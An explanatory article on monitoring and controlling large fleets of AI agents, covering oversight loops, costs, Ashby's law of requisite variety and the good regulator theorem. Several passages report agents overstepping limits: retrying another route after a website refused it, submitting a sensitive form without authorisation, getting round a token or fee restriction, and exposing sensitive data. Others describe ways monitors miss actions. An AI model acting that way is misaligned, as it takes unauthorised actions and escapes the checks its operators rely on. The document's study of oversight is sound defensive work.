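# Monitoring and overseeing large fleets of autonomous AI agents

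## What is a fleet of AI agents, and what does overseeing it involve?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by using tools and acting on outside systems. While a chatbot returns text to the person who asked for it, an agent can place an order, edit a database or fill in a form on somebody else's website, then use the result to choose its next step. An agent's operator is the organisation that deploys it and is responsible for what it does. A fleet is all the agents that one operator runs at the same time, often copies of the same model. Overseeing a fleet means keeping track of what the agents do and stepping in when they do something the operator would not have allowed. An operator with three agents can do this mostly by reading records of their actions, but nobody can read all the records from three thousand agents, so the operator has to choose what to look at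 and what to forbid outright.

Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, describe an agent as a model inside a control loop, together with an interface, a representation of its task's state, and a set of permissions. For oversight, the permissions matter at least as much as the model, because a weak model with a company credit card can do more damage than a strong model without credentials, which can only give advice. Zhu and Cai grade this delegated authority from making recommendations, to taking reversible actions with approval, to directly changing something in the world. They also distinguish three parties: the one that delegates a task, the human who approves actions or takes over on that party's behalf, and the people affected by the agent's actions, who may never have agreed to deal with an agent.

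Some of the most detailed public figures on fleet size come from Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers the oversight of agents as one of three topics. About 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform in August 2026, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, and the company analysed more than a billion agent decisions that month. If all of those decisions came from that platform, each running agent averaged roughly a thousand a day. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August interactive agents were working six times as many hours as employees.

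The longest stretches that agents work without a human turn are also getting longer. Anthropic found that in Claude Code, its coding agent, the 99.9th percentile, which only one stretch in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, though most of the distribution hardly changed. These are coding and research agents inside or around an AI company, and they may be a poor guide to agents that trade with strangers. Software engineering made up nearly half of agent tool calls through Anthropic's public interface, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, so fleets that buy goods in open markets are still unusual.

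### Observing, deciding, intervening

Oversight works as a loop. The operator observes what an agent does, decides whether it is acceptable, and intervenes if it is not. After an intervention, the agent either stops or continues under changed conditions, and the operator observes again.

Observation depends on the trace, the record of what an agent saw, reasoned and did during a task. If an agent is told to buy 400 office chairs, its trace might include the original request, the supplier pages it opened, its reasons for preferring one offer, the order form it submitted and the supplier's reply. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) argue in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take* for an industry-wide trace format that would cover at least the model, tools and data involved.

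To decide whether an agent did wrong, the operator needs something to compare its trace with, and many operators have done the least work on this part. The Indian Express quotes Chetan Arora of Monash University, who says a monitoring system "can only be as good as the boundary it checks against". One of his examples is an agent that OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, had set to summarise public data on medical spending. The agent met a refusal on the website of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer, and tried another route. Arora thinks a refusal followed by a second attempt should always count as a warning sign. But a human researcher who finds one page closed and looks for another is just doing their job, so the trace alone may not be enough to tell whether the agent did wrong. The operator also needs a record, written beforehand, of what the agent was allowed to access.

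The harmful actions on record are often undramatic. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude submitting a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, and working around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee. The company judged that the cases it had found so far had minimal real-world impact. Many agents are built to submit forms, and a bad submission can look much like a good one until someone checks whether it was authorised.

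Intervention can mean blocking a proposed action, pausing the agent or revoking its access to a tool. It can also mean escalation, which is passing the action or trace to a human for a decision. Zhu and Cai warn that having a takeover button does not prove that control is effective. The button is useless to someone who does not know when to press it, or who learns about a payment after the money has left.

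A failure at any one point can defeat the whole loop. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems for dangerous behaviour, described a simple design in which one AI system reviews each action an agent proposes and sends suspicious ones to a human. The Indian Express lists the ways METR found this design could fail. A harmful action may never reach the monitor, which is a failure of observation. The monitor's criteria may not cover the action or may fail to catch it, or the human may wrongly approve it. In these cases, the operator has seen the action but made a bad decision about it.

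### Oversight and control

Manheim and Homewood (2025) argue in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* that "oversight" and "control" differ in important ways, although people use the terms almost interchangeably. They define control as operational, acting before or during operation to prevent failures. Oversight is either a matter of policy and governance or happens after the fact, and it often works by detecting failures, remedying them or creating incentives to avoid future ones. By these definitions, a spending cap in the payment system is control, and a monthly audit of what the agents bought is oversight.

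An alarm that goes off at unusual orders is harder to classify. Manheim and Homewood class it as preventive oversight, which they say always needs control behind it. The alarm prevents nothing unless the person who receives it can stop the order. Recording every step of every agent does not, by itself, allow an operator to prevent losses.

Control alone has a different weakness. It needs either a human judging in real time or a predefined account of what the system may do. Engineers can run a fuel injector unsupervised because they can formalise every situation it will meet, but nobody can do this for an open market, where a supplier may invent a new kind of fraud. Srikumar and Nguyen make the same point in response to the proposal to constrain agents instead of monitoring them, arguing that constraints only cover the failures that someone predicted.

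Manheim and Homewood concede that the boundary between control and oversight depends partly on how the system is described. A factory with a human inspector at the end of an automated line can count as one system with a human inside it, or as a machine plus outside oversight. In the loop above, blocking and pausing are control in their sense, and much of the rest is oversight. They call the two together supervision, though most writers use "oversight" for both.

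### Before, during and after the action

An operator can check an action at three times, and the choice largely determines what the check can achieve.

Under approval before the action, the agent proposes an action and waits for approval. This is what people usually mean by "human in the loop", and it can prevent harm completely if the approver judges well. Manheim and Homewood doubt that approvers do so by default. A human whose job is to tick through predetermined decisions only makes an automated process look supervised, and attention fades as the number of decisions grows.

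In live monitoring, a person or program watches the agent as it works and can interrupt it. Manheim and Homewood use the term "speed mismatch" for cases where harm occurs faster than the overseer can understand the situation and react. Live monitoring therefore suits a negotiation that runs for an hour but does very little for a payment that clears in a second.

Reviewing agents' actions afterwards relies on the traces. This may be good enough when the operator can undo the damage. Banks, for example, catch some fraud only after the transaction and still reverse it in time. But an operator can't undo a leak of customer data, so a review can only help prevent the next one.

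Anthropic combines these timings and leaves nearly all of the checking to AI monitors, which are models or classifiers that check the traces or actions of other agents. According to Mint, an online monitor checks every action before execution, usually within seconds, and it blocked about one decision in 47,000, or at least 21,000 in August. Approval before an action therefore need not involve a person. A separate system checks the activity afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, of which about 50 reach a human.

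How would an outsider judge whether such an arrangement works? Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026) gives the company's three measures as coverage, latency and escalation rate. Manheim and Homewood suggest a crude score for cases where nothing better exists:

coverage × detection × remediation

Coverage is the share of actions that are checked, detection is the share of failures that the check catches, and remediation is the share of caught failures that someone fixes. With full coverage, 80% detection and 50% remediation, for example, the operator fixes 40% of failures (1 × 0.8 × 0.5). A monitor can check every action and still miss most of the failures that matter. Detection is the hardest of the three to measure because it requires knowing about the failures that the check missed, and none of Anthropic's three measures provides it.

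### What oversight costs

The oversight burden is the data, computing and human time needed to observe and control a fleet, plus the delay this adds. Srikumar and Nguyen illustrate much of it with a bank whose agents take on new clients by verifying identities, pulling credit histories and flagging compliance risks.

Oversight starts with data, because the bank cannot check what it did not record. Srikumar and Nguyen argue that logging every model call, reasoning step, tool call and exchange between agents would make the records impractically expensive to keep and process. Other companies also hold some of the data and do not share it. Srikumar and Nguyen do not estimate the bank's logging costs, but OpenAI, a much larger operator, is spending more than $500,000 a day to go through 50 petabytes of data and establish what its agents did in recent incidents, The Indian Express reported.

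Checking agents' output in real time takes computing power. Anthropic's "constitutional classifiers", which look for policy violations in what a model produces, could add more than 20% to the cost of running it. Someone then has to handle the alerts. A reviewer at the bank must tell a defensible judgement about a client from a discriminatory one, which takes time and knowledge of banking. Even ordinary office work takes a long time to review. Wilmers and colleagues estimate that Anthropic's non-technical employees would need half the working week to read everything their agents produce.

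Delay is the drawback of oversight that operators notice soonest, because it reduces the benefit of using agents. In a summary of the same study, Inc. Russia reports that agents spend 80% of the time in Claude sessions waiting for a human to reply. This overstates the delay caused by oversight, because some of that waiting may be for the next instruction rather than for permission. But it does show how slow the human steps are compared with the rest of the process.

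Reducing one of these costs tends to increase another. If the bank stops logging its agents' reasoning, it spends less on storage, but a reviewer who has to judge an odd decision must reconstruct the reasons from the outcome, which takes longer and may not work. An AI monitor saves human hours but uses computing power. Srikumar and Nguyen report that Anthropic cut the overhead of its classifiers from 23% to about 1% by running a light check on all traffic and reserving more intensive analysis for the small share it flags. However, anything the light check passes gets no further analysis.

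An operator that switches from approving agents' actions in advance to reviewing them later frees the agents from waiting, but lengthens the detection delay, the time between the start of a harmful behaviour and its discovery. In March 2026, an internal agent at Meta exposed sensitive user and company data for two hours before anyone caught it.

Srikumar and Nguyen recommend close monitoring for an agent that checks loan applications and light monitoring for one that summarises meeting notes. This reduces the total work of oversight, provided the operator has ranked the risks correctly.

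### An invented fleet

Operators do not publish enough information for a full calculation, so the one here uses an invented fleet. All of the fleet's figures are made up for illustration.

For example, a company might run 1,000 purchasing agents that find suppliers online, compare offers, negotiate, order and pay. They may deal with a person, a shop's website or another company's agent. A consequential action is one that changes something outside the agent's own workspace, such as accepting a price, submitting an order, paying an invoice or sending company data to a supplier. Opening a catalogue page is not a consequential action. A harmful action might be paying a fake supplier or agreeing to a contract that nobody authorised.

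| Quantity (illustration) | Per day |
| --- | --- |
| Consequential actions, at 200 for each of 1,000 agents | 200,000 |
| Harmful actions, at 1 in 10,000 | 20 |
| Actions one reviewer checks, at two minutes each for six hours | 180 |
| Actions ten reviewers check | 1,800 |
| Share of all actions that a human checks | 0.9% |

The harm rate is an assumption. It is nearly five times the rate at which Anthropic's monitor blocked decisions, but the two rates are not comparable because the blocks include false alarms and exclude whatever the monitor missed. Two minutes is enough for a repeat order of printer paper but far too little for a supply contract.

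Hiring enough people to read all 200,000 daily actions is impractical, because the company would need 1,111 reviewers, more people than it has agents. If it keeps its ten reviewers and makes every action wait for their approval, the fleet slows to 1,800 actions a day, fewer than two per agent, which leaves little point in deploying it. If it lets the agents run and has the reviewers read afterwards, 198,200 actions a day go unread. On average, these will include nearly all of the 20 harmful ones, unless something directs the reviewers to them. The operator then has to work out what it can know about its fleet, and what it can prevent, when its reviewers read fewer than one action in a hundred.

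## What does the law of requisite variety say?

The law of requisite variety is a general limit on what a small group can control, such as a team of reviewers who read fewer than one agent action in a hundred. W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist, derived it in the 1950s. He was one of the founders of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. Ashby named the law in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) and returned to it in a later paper, *Requisite Variety and Its Implications* (reprinted 1991).

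In cybernetics, a regulator is anything that responds to disturbances to keep certain quantities, called essential variables, within bounds. An animal's blood temperature and the money a company loses to fraud are examples of essential variables. Variety is the number of distinguishable states or actions a system has. A traffic light that shows red, amber or green has a variety of three, however complicated its wiring.

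### The table game

Ashby introduces the law as a game between two players. D, the disturbance, picks a row of a table. R, the regulator, sees D's choice and then picks a column. The cell where the row and column meet gives the outcome, and R wins if the outcome is *a*.

| D's move | α | β | γ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | b | a | c |
| 2 | a | c | b |
| 3 | c | b | a |

R can always win this game by answering 1 with β, 2 with α and 3 with γ. R could force *b* or *c* just as reliably, so anyone who chooses R's target controls the result, whatever D does.

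A second table, adapted from Ashby's, is less kind to R:

| D's move | α | β | γ | δ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | d | b | a | a |
| 2 | d | a | a | d |
| 3 | a | d | a | a |
| 4 | b | d | a | b |
| 5 | a | d | b | d |

Every row contains an *a*, so R can still get *a* every time. But R can't always get *b*, because row 3 has none, and can never get *c*, because it isn't in the table. Column γ gives *a* in every row except row 5, so if D never played 5, R could get *a* by answering γ every time without looking at D's move.

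Blind play of this sort makes it hard to prove anything general, so Ashby rules it out by considering only tables in which no outcome appears twice in the same column. To keep the outcome the same, R then has to change its answer whenever D changes its move.

### Counting the outcomes

Here is an invented table that meets this condition, with 12 disturbances and 3 responses. The last two columns show R's best response to each disturbance and the outcome.

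| D's move | α | β | γ | R's answer | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | a | e | f | α | a |
| 2 | f | a | e | β | a |
| 3 | e | f | a | γ | a |
| 4 | b | g | h | α | b |
| 5 | h | b | g | β | b |
| 6 | g | h | b | γ | b |
| 7 | c | i | j | α | c |
| 8 | j | c | i | β | c |
| 9 | i | j | c | γ | c |
| 10 | d | k | l | α | d |
| 11 | l | d | k | β | d |
| 12 | k | l | d | γ | d |

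R ends up with four different outcomes and can't get the number any lower. It has only three responses for 12 disturbances, so it must use at least one of them for four disturbances or more. Those four cells are in the same column, where no outcome repeats, so they hold four different outcomes. The same argument works for any table of this type:

number of outcomes ≥ number of disturbances ÷ number of responses

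With two responses, at least six outcomes would remain, and R would need 12 responses to have any chance of holding the outcome constant. Ashby gives the example of a press photographer whose 20 subjects differ in distance and brightness. To get uniformly good negatives, the photographer needs a camera with at least 20 settings.

The formula gives a minimum, and R may not be able to reach it. Ashby illustrates this with a table of nine rows and three columns, where the minimum is three outcomes. R's best play in that table leaves five, partly because one row gives the same outcome whatever R does, and that outcome appears in no other row.

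Ashby usually measures variety in logarithms, which turns the division into a subtraction. If V_D, V_R and V_O are the logarithms of the numbers of disturbances, responses and outcomes, then V_O ≥ V_D − V_R. In base 2, which measures variety in bits, the 12 disturbances have a variety of 3.58 bits and the three responses 1.58 bits, so the minimum is 2 bits, or four outcomes. Ashby's slogan "variety can destroy variety" means that, if D's variety stays the same, R can lower this minimum only by having more variety of its own.

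### The entropy form

Counting treats a disturbance that comes every minute like one that comes once a century. Ashby therefore proves a second version with entropy, the measure of uncertainty that Claude Shannon introduced in his theory of communication. If a quantity X takes its values with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, its entropy in bits is

H(X) = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

The entropy is zero if X always has the same value, and log₂ n if X has n equally likely values. D is the disturbance, R is the response, and E is the outcome for the essential variables. H(R|D) is the uncertainty about R that remains once D is known.

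In terms of entropy, the rule that no outcome repeats within a column becomes the condition that, for a given response R, the outcome E is at least as uncertain as the disturbance D: H(E|R) ≥ H(D|R).

1. H(D) + H(R|D) = H(R) + H(D|R), because both sides equal the joint entropy of D and R.
2. By the condition, the right-hand side is at most H(R) + H(E|R).
3. This is at most H(R) + H(E), because knowing R cannot, on average, make E more uncertain.

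Rearranging gives

H(E) ≥ H(D) − [H(R) − H(R|D)]

If the response is a function of the disturbance, H(R|D) is zero, and what remains is the usual form of the law:

H(E) ≥ H(D) − H(R)

The longer version shows more clearly why observation matters. The part in square brackets is the mutual information between D and R, which measures how much the response reveals about the disturbance. If a regulator has a thousand possible responses but chooses among them without knowing the disturbance, H(R) is large but H(R|D) is just as large, so the bracketed part is zero. The outcomes then stay as uncertain as the disturbances, however many responses the regulator has.

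If the 12 disturbances in the invented table are equally likely, the entropy form gives the same 2 bits as before. Suppose instead that one disturbance makes up 90% of cases and the other eleven share the remaining 10% equally. R can keep one response for the common disturbance and divide the rare ones between the other two responses, which lowers the minimum to about a quarter of a bit. At least four outcomes are still possible. Because entropy is an average, it can be low even when one of the rare outcomes is ruinous.

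### The regulator as a channel

Ashby connects his law to Shannon's Theorem 10, under which a correction channel can't remove more noise from a message than the amount of information it can carry. In Ashby's version, the disturbance is the noise, the regulator is the correction channel, and the message is an outcome that never changes and so has zero entropy. He concludes that a regulator's capacity to regulate cannot exceed its capacity as a channel of communication.

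An exercise in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* describes a general facing an army of ten divisions, each of which can manoeuvre with a variety of a million bits a day. His intelligence comes through ten signallers, who each send 60 letters a minute, at 2 bits a letter, for eight hours a day. Together they can send him 576,000 bits a day, less than 6% of the enemy's 10 million, so he cannot achieve complete regulation. He would need more capacity for giving orders as well as for receiving intelligence, because he can dictate only 500 bits a minute for 12 hours, or 360,000 bits a day.

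### What the law assumes

The list of disturbances has to be set before they can be counted, and it has to stay the same. The list can be very long, because Ashby allows a single disturbance to be a whole pattern, such as a particular set of trains that reach a railway signalman at once. If chance also affects the outcome, he adds the chance events to the list. How to handle new disturbances that keep appearing is a separate problem.

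The table also has to stay the same, so that a given disturbance and response always lead to the same outcome. Ashby describes the table as the hard external world, which the regulator has to take for granted. Anyone who builds a sea wall changes the table and has to redo the count.

The assumption that real situations violate most readily is that no outcome repeats within a column. Ashby relaxes it by letting an outcome appear up to k times in a column, which changes the minimum number of outcomes to the number of disturbances divided by the product of k and the number of responses. With 12 disturbances and 3 responses, the minimum is two outcomes if k = 2 and one if k = 4. Ashby contrasts a fencer without armour, who must watch his opponent closely and parry each thrust, with a tortoise, whose shell reduces the effect of bites and blows to almost nothing without the tortoise needing to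 know what is attacking it. A spending cap on an AI agent works more like the shell, because it limits spending whatever the cause.

R must also see the disturbance before it responds, and finish responding before the outcome begins. A mouse that bolts when it sees the cat meets this requirement, but a thermostat does not, because it detects a cold draught only once the temperature has dropped. The minimum still applies to a thermostat, but a thermostat can never hold the temperature perfectly constant, because the steadier it keeps the temperature, the less information it gets about draughts. *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) calls this kind of regulation "primitive and demonstrably inferior". It gives the contrasting example of a cow in an icy wind, which starts producing heat when its skin feels the cold, before its blood has cooled. Correcting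 errors after they appear can still be very useful where errors come in degrees, because a small error gives warning of a large one, but it is much less useful if the first error is already a disaster.

Someone has to decide which outcomes are acceptable. Ashby takes such goals as given, for example that a cat must keep dry and a fish must keep wet. The law concerns only the number of outcomes, so the four in the invented table could all be harmless or all be dreadful. No outcome appears more than once in a column, so R can secure any particular outcome against at most three of the 12 disturbances. If two outcomes are acceptable, R can cope with at most six. R can cope with all 12 only if the number of acceptable outcomes times the number of responses is at least 12.

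### Looser versions of the law

The law is often simplified to the rule that a controller must have at least as much variety as what it controls. Gershenson (2014) describes it this way in *Requisite Variety, Autopoiesis, and Self-organization*, and the *Law of Requisite Variety* entry in Principia Cybernetica Web, an online reference work on cybernetics, has much the same wording. Gershenson's example is a robot that installs four types of screw and so must distinguish four situations and act differently in each. If two more types are added, it needs six responses.

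This is right for the robot, because each screw needs its own treatment and only one result is acceptable, but it is too strong as a general rule. With four acceptable outcomes, three responses can be enough for 12 disturbances, and if outcomes repeat within a column, a single response may be enough. The simpler form also replaces the disturbances with the whole controlled system, although much of what happens inside a system may never affect the essential variables.

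Dewhurst (1991), in *The Status of Requisite Variety*, objects that the law is "a limited tautology" which people mistake for an empirical truth. He accepts that it offers one strategy that works in certain situations, but warns that designers who rely on it may overlook other ways to build an effective controller. Ashby would have agreed with part of this, since he wrote that the law "owes nothing to experiment" and concerns only the possible arrangements of a table. But he also applied it to the world, arguing that Hitler's power to regulate Germany, commonly described as total, amounted to "just 1 man-power, and no more", and adding that the future would have to test this. The theorem needs no test, but applying it to a country requires testing whether the country resembles a table without repeats. There are reasons to doubt that it does, since one curfew order can keep millions of people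 indoors.

### The good regulator theorem

In 1970, Conant and Ashby extended the theory by claiming that a regulator must contain a model of what it regulates. *A straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem* (2024) reports that their paper has over 1,700 citations and that there is debate about whether it shows what its title claims.

In their setup, the system is in some state S, the regulator gives a response R, and the two together determine an outcome Z. The probabilities of the system's states are fixed. A regulator is optimal if it makes the entropy of the outcomes, H(Z), as low as possible. Low entropy alone is a strange standard of success, because a regulator that brings about the same disaster every time has an H(Z) of zero.

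The proof supposes that an optimal regulator sometimes responds to the same state in two ways that lead to different outcomes. If one outcome occurs 60% of the time overall and the other 40%, the entropy is 0.97 bits. The regulator could shift some of its choices towards the more common outcome, and a 70 to 30 split would lower the entropy to 0.88 bits, so it was not optimal. All the responses an optimal regulator uses in a given state must therefore lead to the same outcome, and it can keep one and drop the rest without loss. Its response is then a function of the system's state, which is all Conant and Ashby mean by a "model". They acknowledge that other optimal regulators may not be models in this sense, but call those unnecessarily complex.

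In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021), John Wentworth writes that he may never have seen a mathematics paper with a more misleading title and summary. He objects that its definition of a model is too broad. A regulator that merely copies the system's state as its output would count, however complex the system. So would a regulator that always gives the same response, if that response happens to be best in every state, as γ is in the second table above when D never plays 5. Wentworth also objects that the proof assumes the regulator knows the system's state perfectly, so it has nothing to work out. *Thoughts on the good regulator theorem* (2022) similarly concludes that the main theorem is correct but trivial.

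Wentworth repairs the theorem in stages. He first lets the regulator see only some data about the system, and judges the regulator's results by expected utility (their average value) instead of entropy. The simplest optimal regulator then behaves as if it had used the data to work out how probable each state of the system is, and chosen its response from those probabilities alone. But a regulator can behave this way without calculating any probabilities internally.

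Wentworth needs stronger conditions to show that a regulator must contain a model. The regulator has to decide optimally. It receives information in two batches, and from the first it stores only what it will need when the second arrives. The second batch can present it with so many different decisions that any difference in what the first batch revealed about the system could matter. Under these conditions, what the regulator stores must be equivalent to a full set of probabilities for the system's states. A regulator that always faces the same decision can discard everything irrelevant to that decision.

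## Does requisite variety rule out human oversight of large fleets?

Some writers on AI governance use Ashby's law to argue that people cannot oversee a large fleet of agents. *The CASE Framework* (Telukunta, Lilis and Baron, 2026) goes furthest. It applies cybernetics to teams of humans and agents and concludes that unaided human oversight "fails mathematically, not managerially". If this is right, an operator whose reviewers work without machine help can't fix the problem with money or better management.

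The argument has three premises:

1. A regulator can keep an essential variable within bounds only if its responses match the variety of the disturbances it faces.
2. The variety of agents' behaviour grows combinatorially with the number of agents, the tools they can use and their autonomy.
3. The variety of human cognition is fixed.

As the fleet grows, the agents' variety must therefore overtake the humans'. Telukunta and colleagues don't want operators to give up on human oversight. They introduce a gain, G, which stands for automated triage, summaries, tiered escalation, supervision by AI and anything else that extends what a person can handle. Their condition for real oversight is

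V_human × G ≥ V_agents

The condition has to hold at the busiest moment, not just on average, and they want operators to treat any shortfall as a reason not to deploy. A company that automates deployment can add agents faster than it adds supervision, so G has to keep rising. Based on their experience running agent platforms for large companies, they report that oversight became the limiting factor once deployment was easy, though they give no figures.

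Janssen (2026), whom they cite, is more cautious. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* argues that a single audit is the wrong kind of oversight for a fleet whose agents choose their own paths, because the audit acts once while the agents keep producing new behaviour. Janssen calls this "an application, not an information-theoretic proof". Ashby proved a theorem about tables of disturbances, responses and outcomes, so applying it to fleets as a theorem requires first showing that a fleet and its overseers form a table of the right kind. In *Ashby's law of requisite variety*, Berrisford (2019) similarly complains that applying the law to human institutions is "more art than science".

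### An inequality that every overseer satisfies

Before they introduce G, Telukunta and colleagues state the requirement in terms of entropy:

H(O) ≥ H(A) − H(A|O)

H(A) is the entropy of the agents' behaviour, H(O) is the variety of the oversight system, and H(A|O) is the uncertainty about the agents' behaviour that remains for someone who knows how the overseer responded.

The right-hand side is the mutual information between A and O, which can never exceed the entropy of either. The inequality therefore holds for every possible overseer, so satisfying it is no evidence of good oversight. If a reviewer approves everything unread, H(O) is zero and the approvals contain no information about the agents, so the inequality becomes 0 ≥ 0. If a reviewer decides by tossing a coin, H(O) is one bit and the decisions still contain no information about the agents, so the inequality becomes 1 ≥ 0.

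A real condition has to limit the uncertainty that is left over. If no outcome repeats within a column of Ashby's table, the outcomes are at least as uncertain as H(A|O). An operator that can tolerate at most t bits of uncertainty in its outcomes therefore needs

H(A|O) ≤ t

Suppose an agent's next action is equally likely to be any of 1,024 kinds, which is 10 bits, and the operator can tolerate 2 bits of uncertainty about the outcome. The overseer's responses then have to carry at least 8 bits of information about the action. An overseer who can only approve or block provides at most 1 bit and fails. This version rules out some overseers and not others, but it still depends on the assumption about columns and doesn't require any of the remaining outcomes to be good.

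### Counting behaviours and counting bits

The claim that agents' variety grows combinatorially is true if variety means the number of possible joint behaviours, because n agents that can each behave in k ways have kⁿ of them. But variety can also be measured as the logarithm of that number, n log k, which grows only in proportion to the number of agents.

| Agents with 10 equally likely behaviours each (illustration) | Joint behaviours | Bits |
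| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10 | 3.3 |
| 10 | 10¹⁰ | 33 |
| 100 | 10¹⁰⁰ | 332 |
| 1,000 | 10¹⁰⁰⁰ | 3,322 |

Reviewers' responses multiply in the same way. If one reviewer has 10 possible responses, 1,000 reviewers have 10¹⁰⁰⁰ joint responses, so a team's variety grows with its size even if each person's is fixed. An operator can keep up by hiring reviewers in proportion to its number of agents. The 1,111 reviewers that the invented fleet would need would be absurdly expensive, but that is a managerial problem rather than a limit set by requisite variety.

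The unit also determines how large G has to be, and Telukunta and colleagues don't specify whether V is a count or a number of bits. With the 1,000 agents in the table and one supervisor who has 10 responses, G must be 10⁹⁹⁹ if V is a count and 1,000 if V is in bits. No technology could provide a gain of 10⁹⁹⁹, but an engineer could at least attempt a gain of 1,000. Telukunta and colleagues want auditors to ask companies for their variety calculations, but concede that the entropy of agents' behaviour is hard to estimate precisely in production. Their worked example rates a company's maturity but doesn't give values for V_agents, V_human or G.

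Interaction between agents doesn't by itself make the number of bits grow faster than the fleet. As long as each agent has a fixed set of behaviours, the joint entropy can't exceed the sum of the agents' separate entropies. It is lower if the agents influence or copy one another, because one agent's behaviour then helps to predict the others'.

A fleet's variety grows faster than linearly when each new agent gives the existing agents more possible actions. Suppose each agent in a fleet of 1,000 can message one other agent. Choosing among 999 recipients adds about 10 bits per agent, or 10,000 bits for the fleet, and the total grows as n log n. If each agent can instead message any combination of the others, it makes 999 separate yes-or-no choices, which add 999 bits per agent, or 999,000 for the fleet. Doubling the fleet then roughly quadruples the total. In either case, a fixed ratio of reviewers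 to agents is no longer enough unless the operator restricts which agents can contact each other.

Telukunta and colleagues also say that the number of interactions between pairs of agents can grow with the square of the fleet's size, but they are counting sources of risk rather than entropy. A thousand agents form 499,500 pairs, and checking every pair would be a great deal of work even if the pairs added no entropy. They would add none if the two agents' separate behaviours fully determined what happened between them.

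Agents may also acquire new behaviours without the fleet growing. Romanchuk and Bondar (2026), in *AI Space Physics*, point out that a system of agents can add tools, privileges or connections that have no immediate effect on the outside world but widen what the system can do later. They would require a decision on each such expansion, just as they would for a payment. An operator that does this at least knows when k increases.

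### What the operator has to keep within bounds

The premise that responses must be as varied as disturbances is the looser version of Ashby's law, and it is too strong for an operator that can accept many different outcomes. The operator can also ignore most of what its agents do. An agent that orders chairs could word its message to the supplier in thousands of ways, but few of the differences would affect how much money the company loses or what data it leaks. *An Introduction to Cybernetics* covers the case where someone must regulate a "very large system", one too big to specify fully, without ever knowing all of it.

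*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausible goals and reliably achieve them. In its example, a shepherd who relies on a sheepdog and doesn't command each sheep still has meaningful control of the flock. A delivery company that loses a truck can send another and still deliver the goods, but if an earthquake puts most of its drivers out of action at once, it loses control of its deliveries. An operator whose agents are all copies of one model should similarly worry about many of them failing at once.

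The choice of variable makes a large difference in the invented fleet. Suppose each of its 200,000 daily consequential actions is equally likely to be any of 1,000 kinds. The actions then have an entropy of about 2 million bits a day. If the operator only cares whether each action is harmful, and one in 10,000 is, independently of the others, the entropy falls to about 0.0015 bits per action, or 295 bits a day. Ten reviewers who each make 180 decisions a day to approve or block can produce up to 1,800 bits a day, about six times as much.

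By this measure the reviewers have more than enough variety to stop all 20 harmful actions, provided they know which ones to look at. Ashby's law assumes that the regulator sees the disturbance, but here someone or something has to examine all 200,000 actions to find the 20. The obstacle is the labour, computing and errors involved in that search, which the law doesn't measure.

Janssen argues that a legal condition becomes an essential variable only when someone has made it measurable, set up a way to sense it, and connected it to a decision rule and an intervention. For example, "No customer data leaves the company" doesn't qualify if the records show that an agent sent a file but not what kind of data was in it.

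Romanchuk and Bondar propose monitoring the boundary where an agent's actions take effect outside the system, rather than the agent's hidden reasoning. Each action that crosses the boundary is allowed, rejected or quarantined. They divide the boundary into eight channels, including the network, money and the starting of new agents, and accept that the guarantee of complete coverage fails if the list omits a channel. The operator can therefore ignore most behaviour only if it knows every route by which behaviour can cause harm, which is difficult in an open market.

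### Stopping as a response to everything

Ashby's minimum assumes that no outcome appears twice in the same column. Stopping an agent breaks this assumption, as in this illustration:

| What the agent is about to do | If the operator allows it | If the operator stops it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reorder paper from a known supplier | The paper arrives | Nothing changes |
| Buy chairs from a new, honest supplier | The chairs arrive | Nothing changes |
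| Pay a fake supplier | The money is gone | Nothing changes |
| Accept a contract nobody authorised | The company is in a dispute | Nothing changes |

The last column has the same outcome in every row, and would even if the table had a million rows. The operator can get that outcome without looking at what the agent is doing. So a human with one reliable stop button can keep a fleet of any size from doing further harm, and any general proof that human variety is too small for this must be wrong.

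The company loses the paper and the chairs. At the invented harm rate of one in 10,000, stopping every agent holds up 9,999 harmless actions for each harmful one. To get the goods without the losses, the operator has to tell the first two rows from the last two, so it needs to observe its agents again. But it needs only one bit of information about each action, however many kinds of purchase there are.

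Stopping an agent is not always safe either. If the operator halts it after it has paid for the chairs but before it has given a delivery address, the company may lose the money and not get the chairs. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that emergency kill switches and rollbacks might not work for AI agents.

*AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) proposes the less disruptive response of holding only the action that needs human authority and letting the agent continue with whatever doesn't depend on it. While a payment for chairs waits for approval, the agent could compare printers but couldn't arrange the chairs' delivery. This requires software that traces which planned actions depend on which others. The proposal is partly meant to protect oversight, since a company has a reason to check less if every check halts work.

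### Beer's variety engineering

Stafford Beer, a British management theorist, treated Ashby's law as advice on how to design an organisation. As Telukunta and colleagues describe his work, managers cope by attenuating the variety that reaches them and amplifying their own. For example, a manager attenuates variety by reading a weekly summary instead of every invoice, and amplifies their own by issuing one rule that 1,000 agents have to follow. Read this way, the law suggests what to build so that humans can oversee a large fleet, rather than ruling oversight out.

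G combines attenuation and amplification in one number, so it is easy to overlook how the attenuation works. If an operator takes a tool away from its agents, the behaviour that needed the tool disappears. Filtering what reviewers see also reduces their work, but the behaviour continues unseen. Summaries have the same weakness. As Zhu and Cai note, a user who approves a high-level plan can't catch an error in the details of a single command. However skilled the reviewer is, a response based only on a summary can't contain more information about the agents' behaviour than the summary does.

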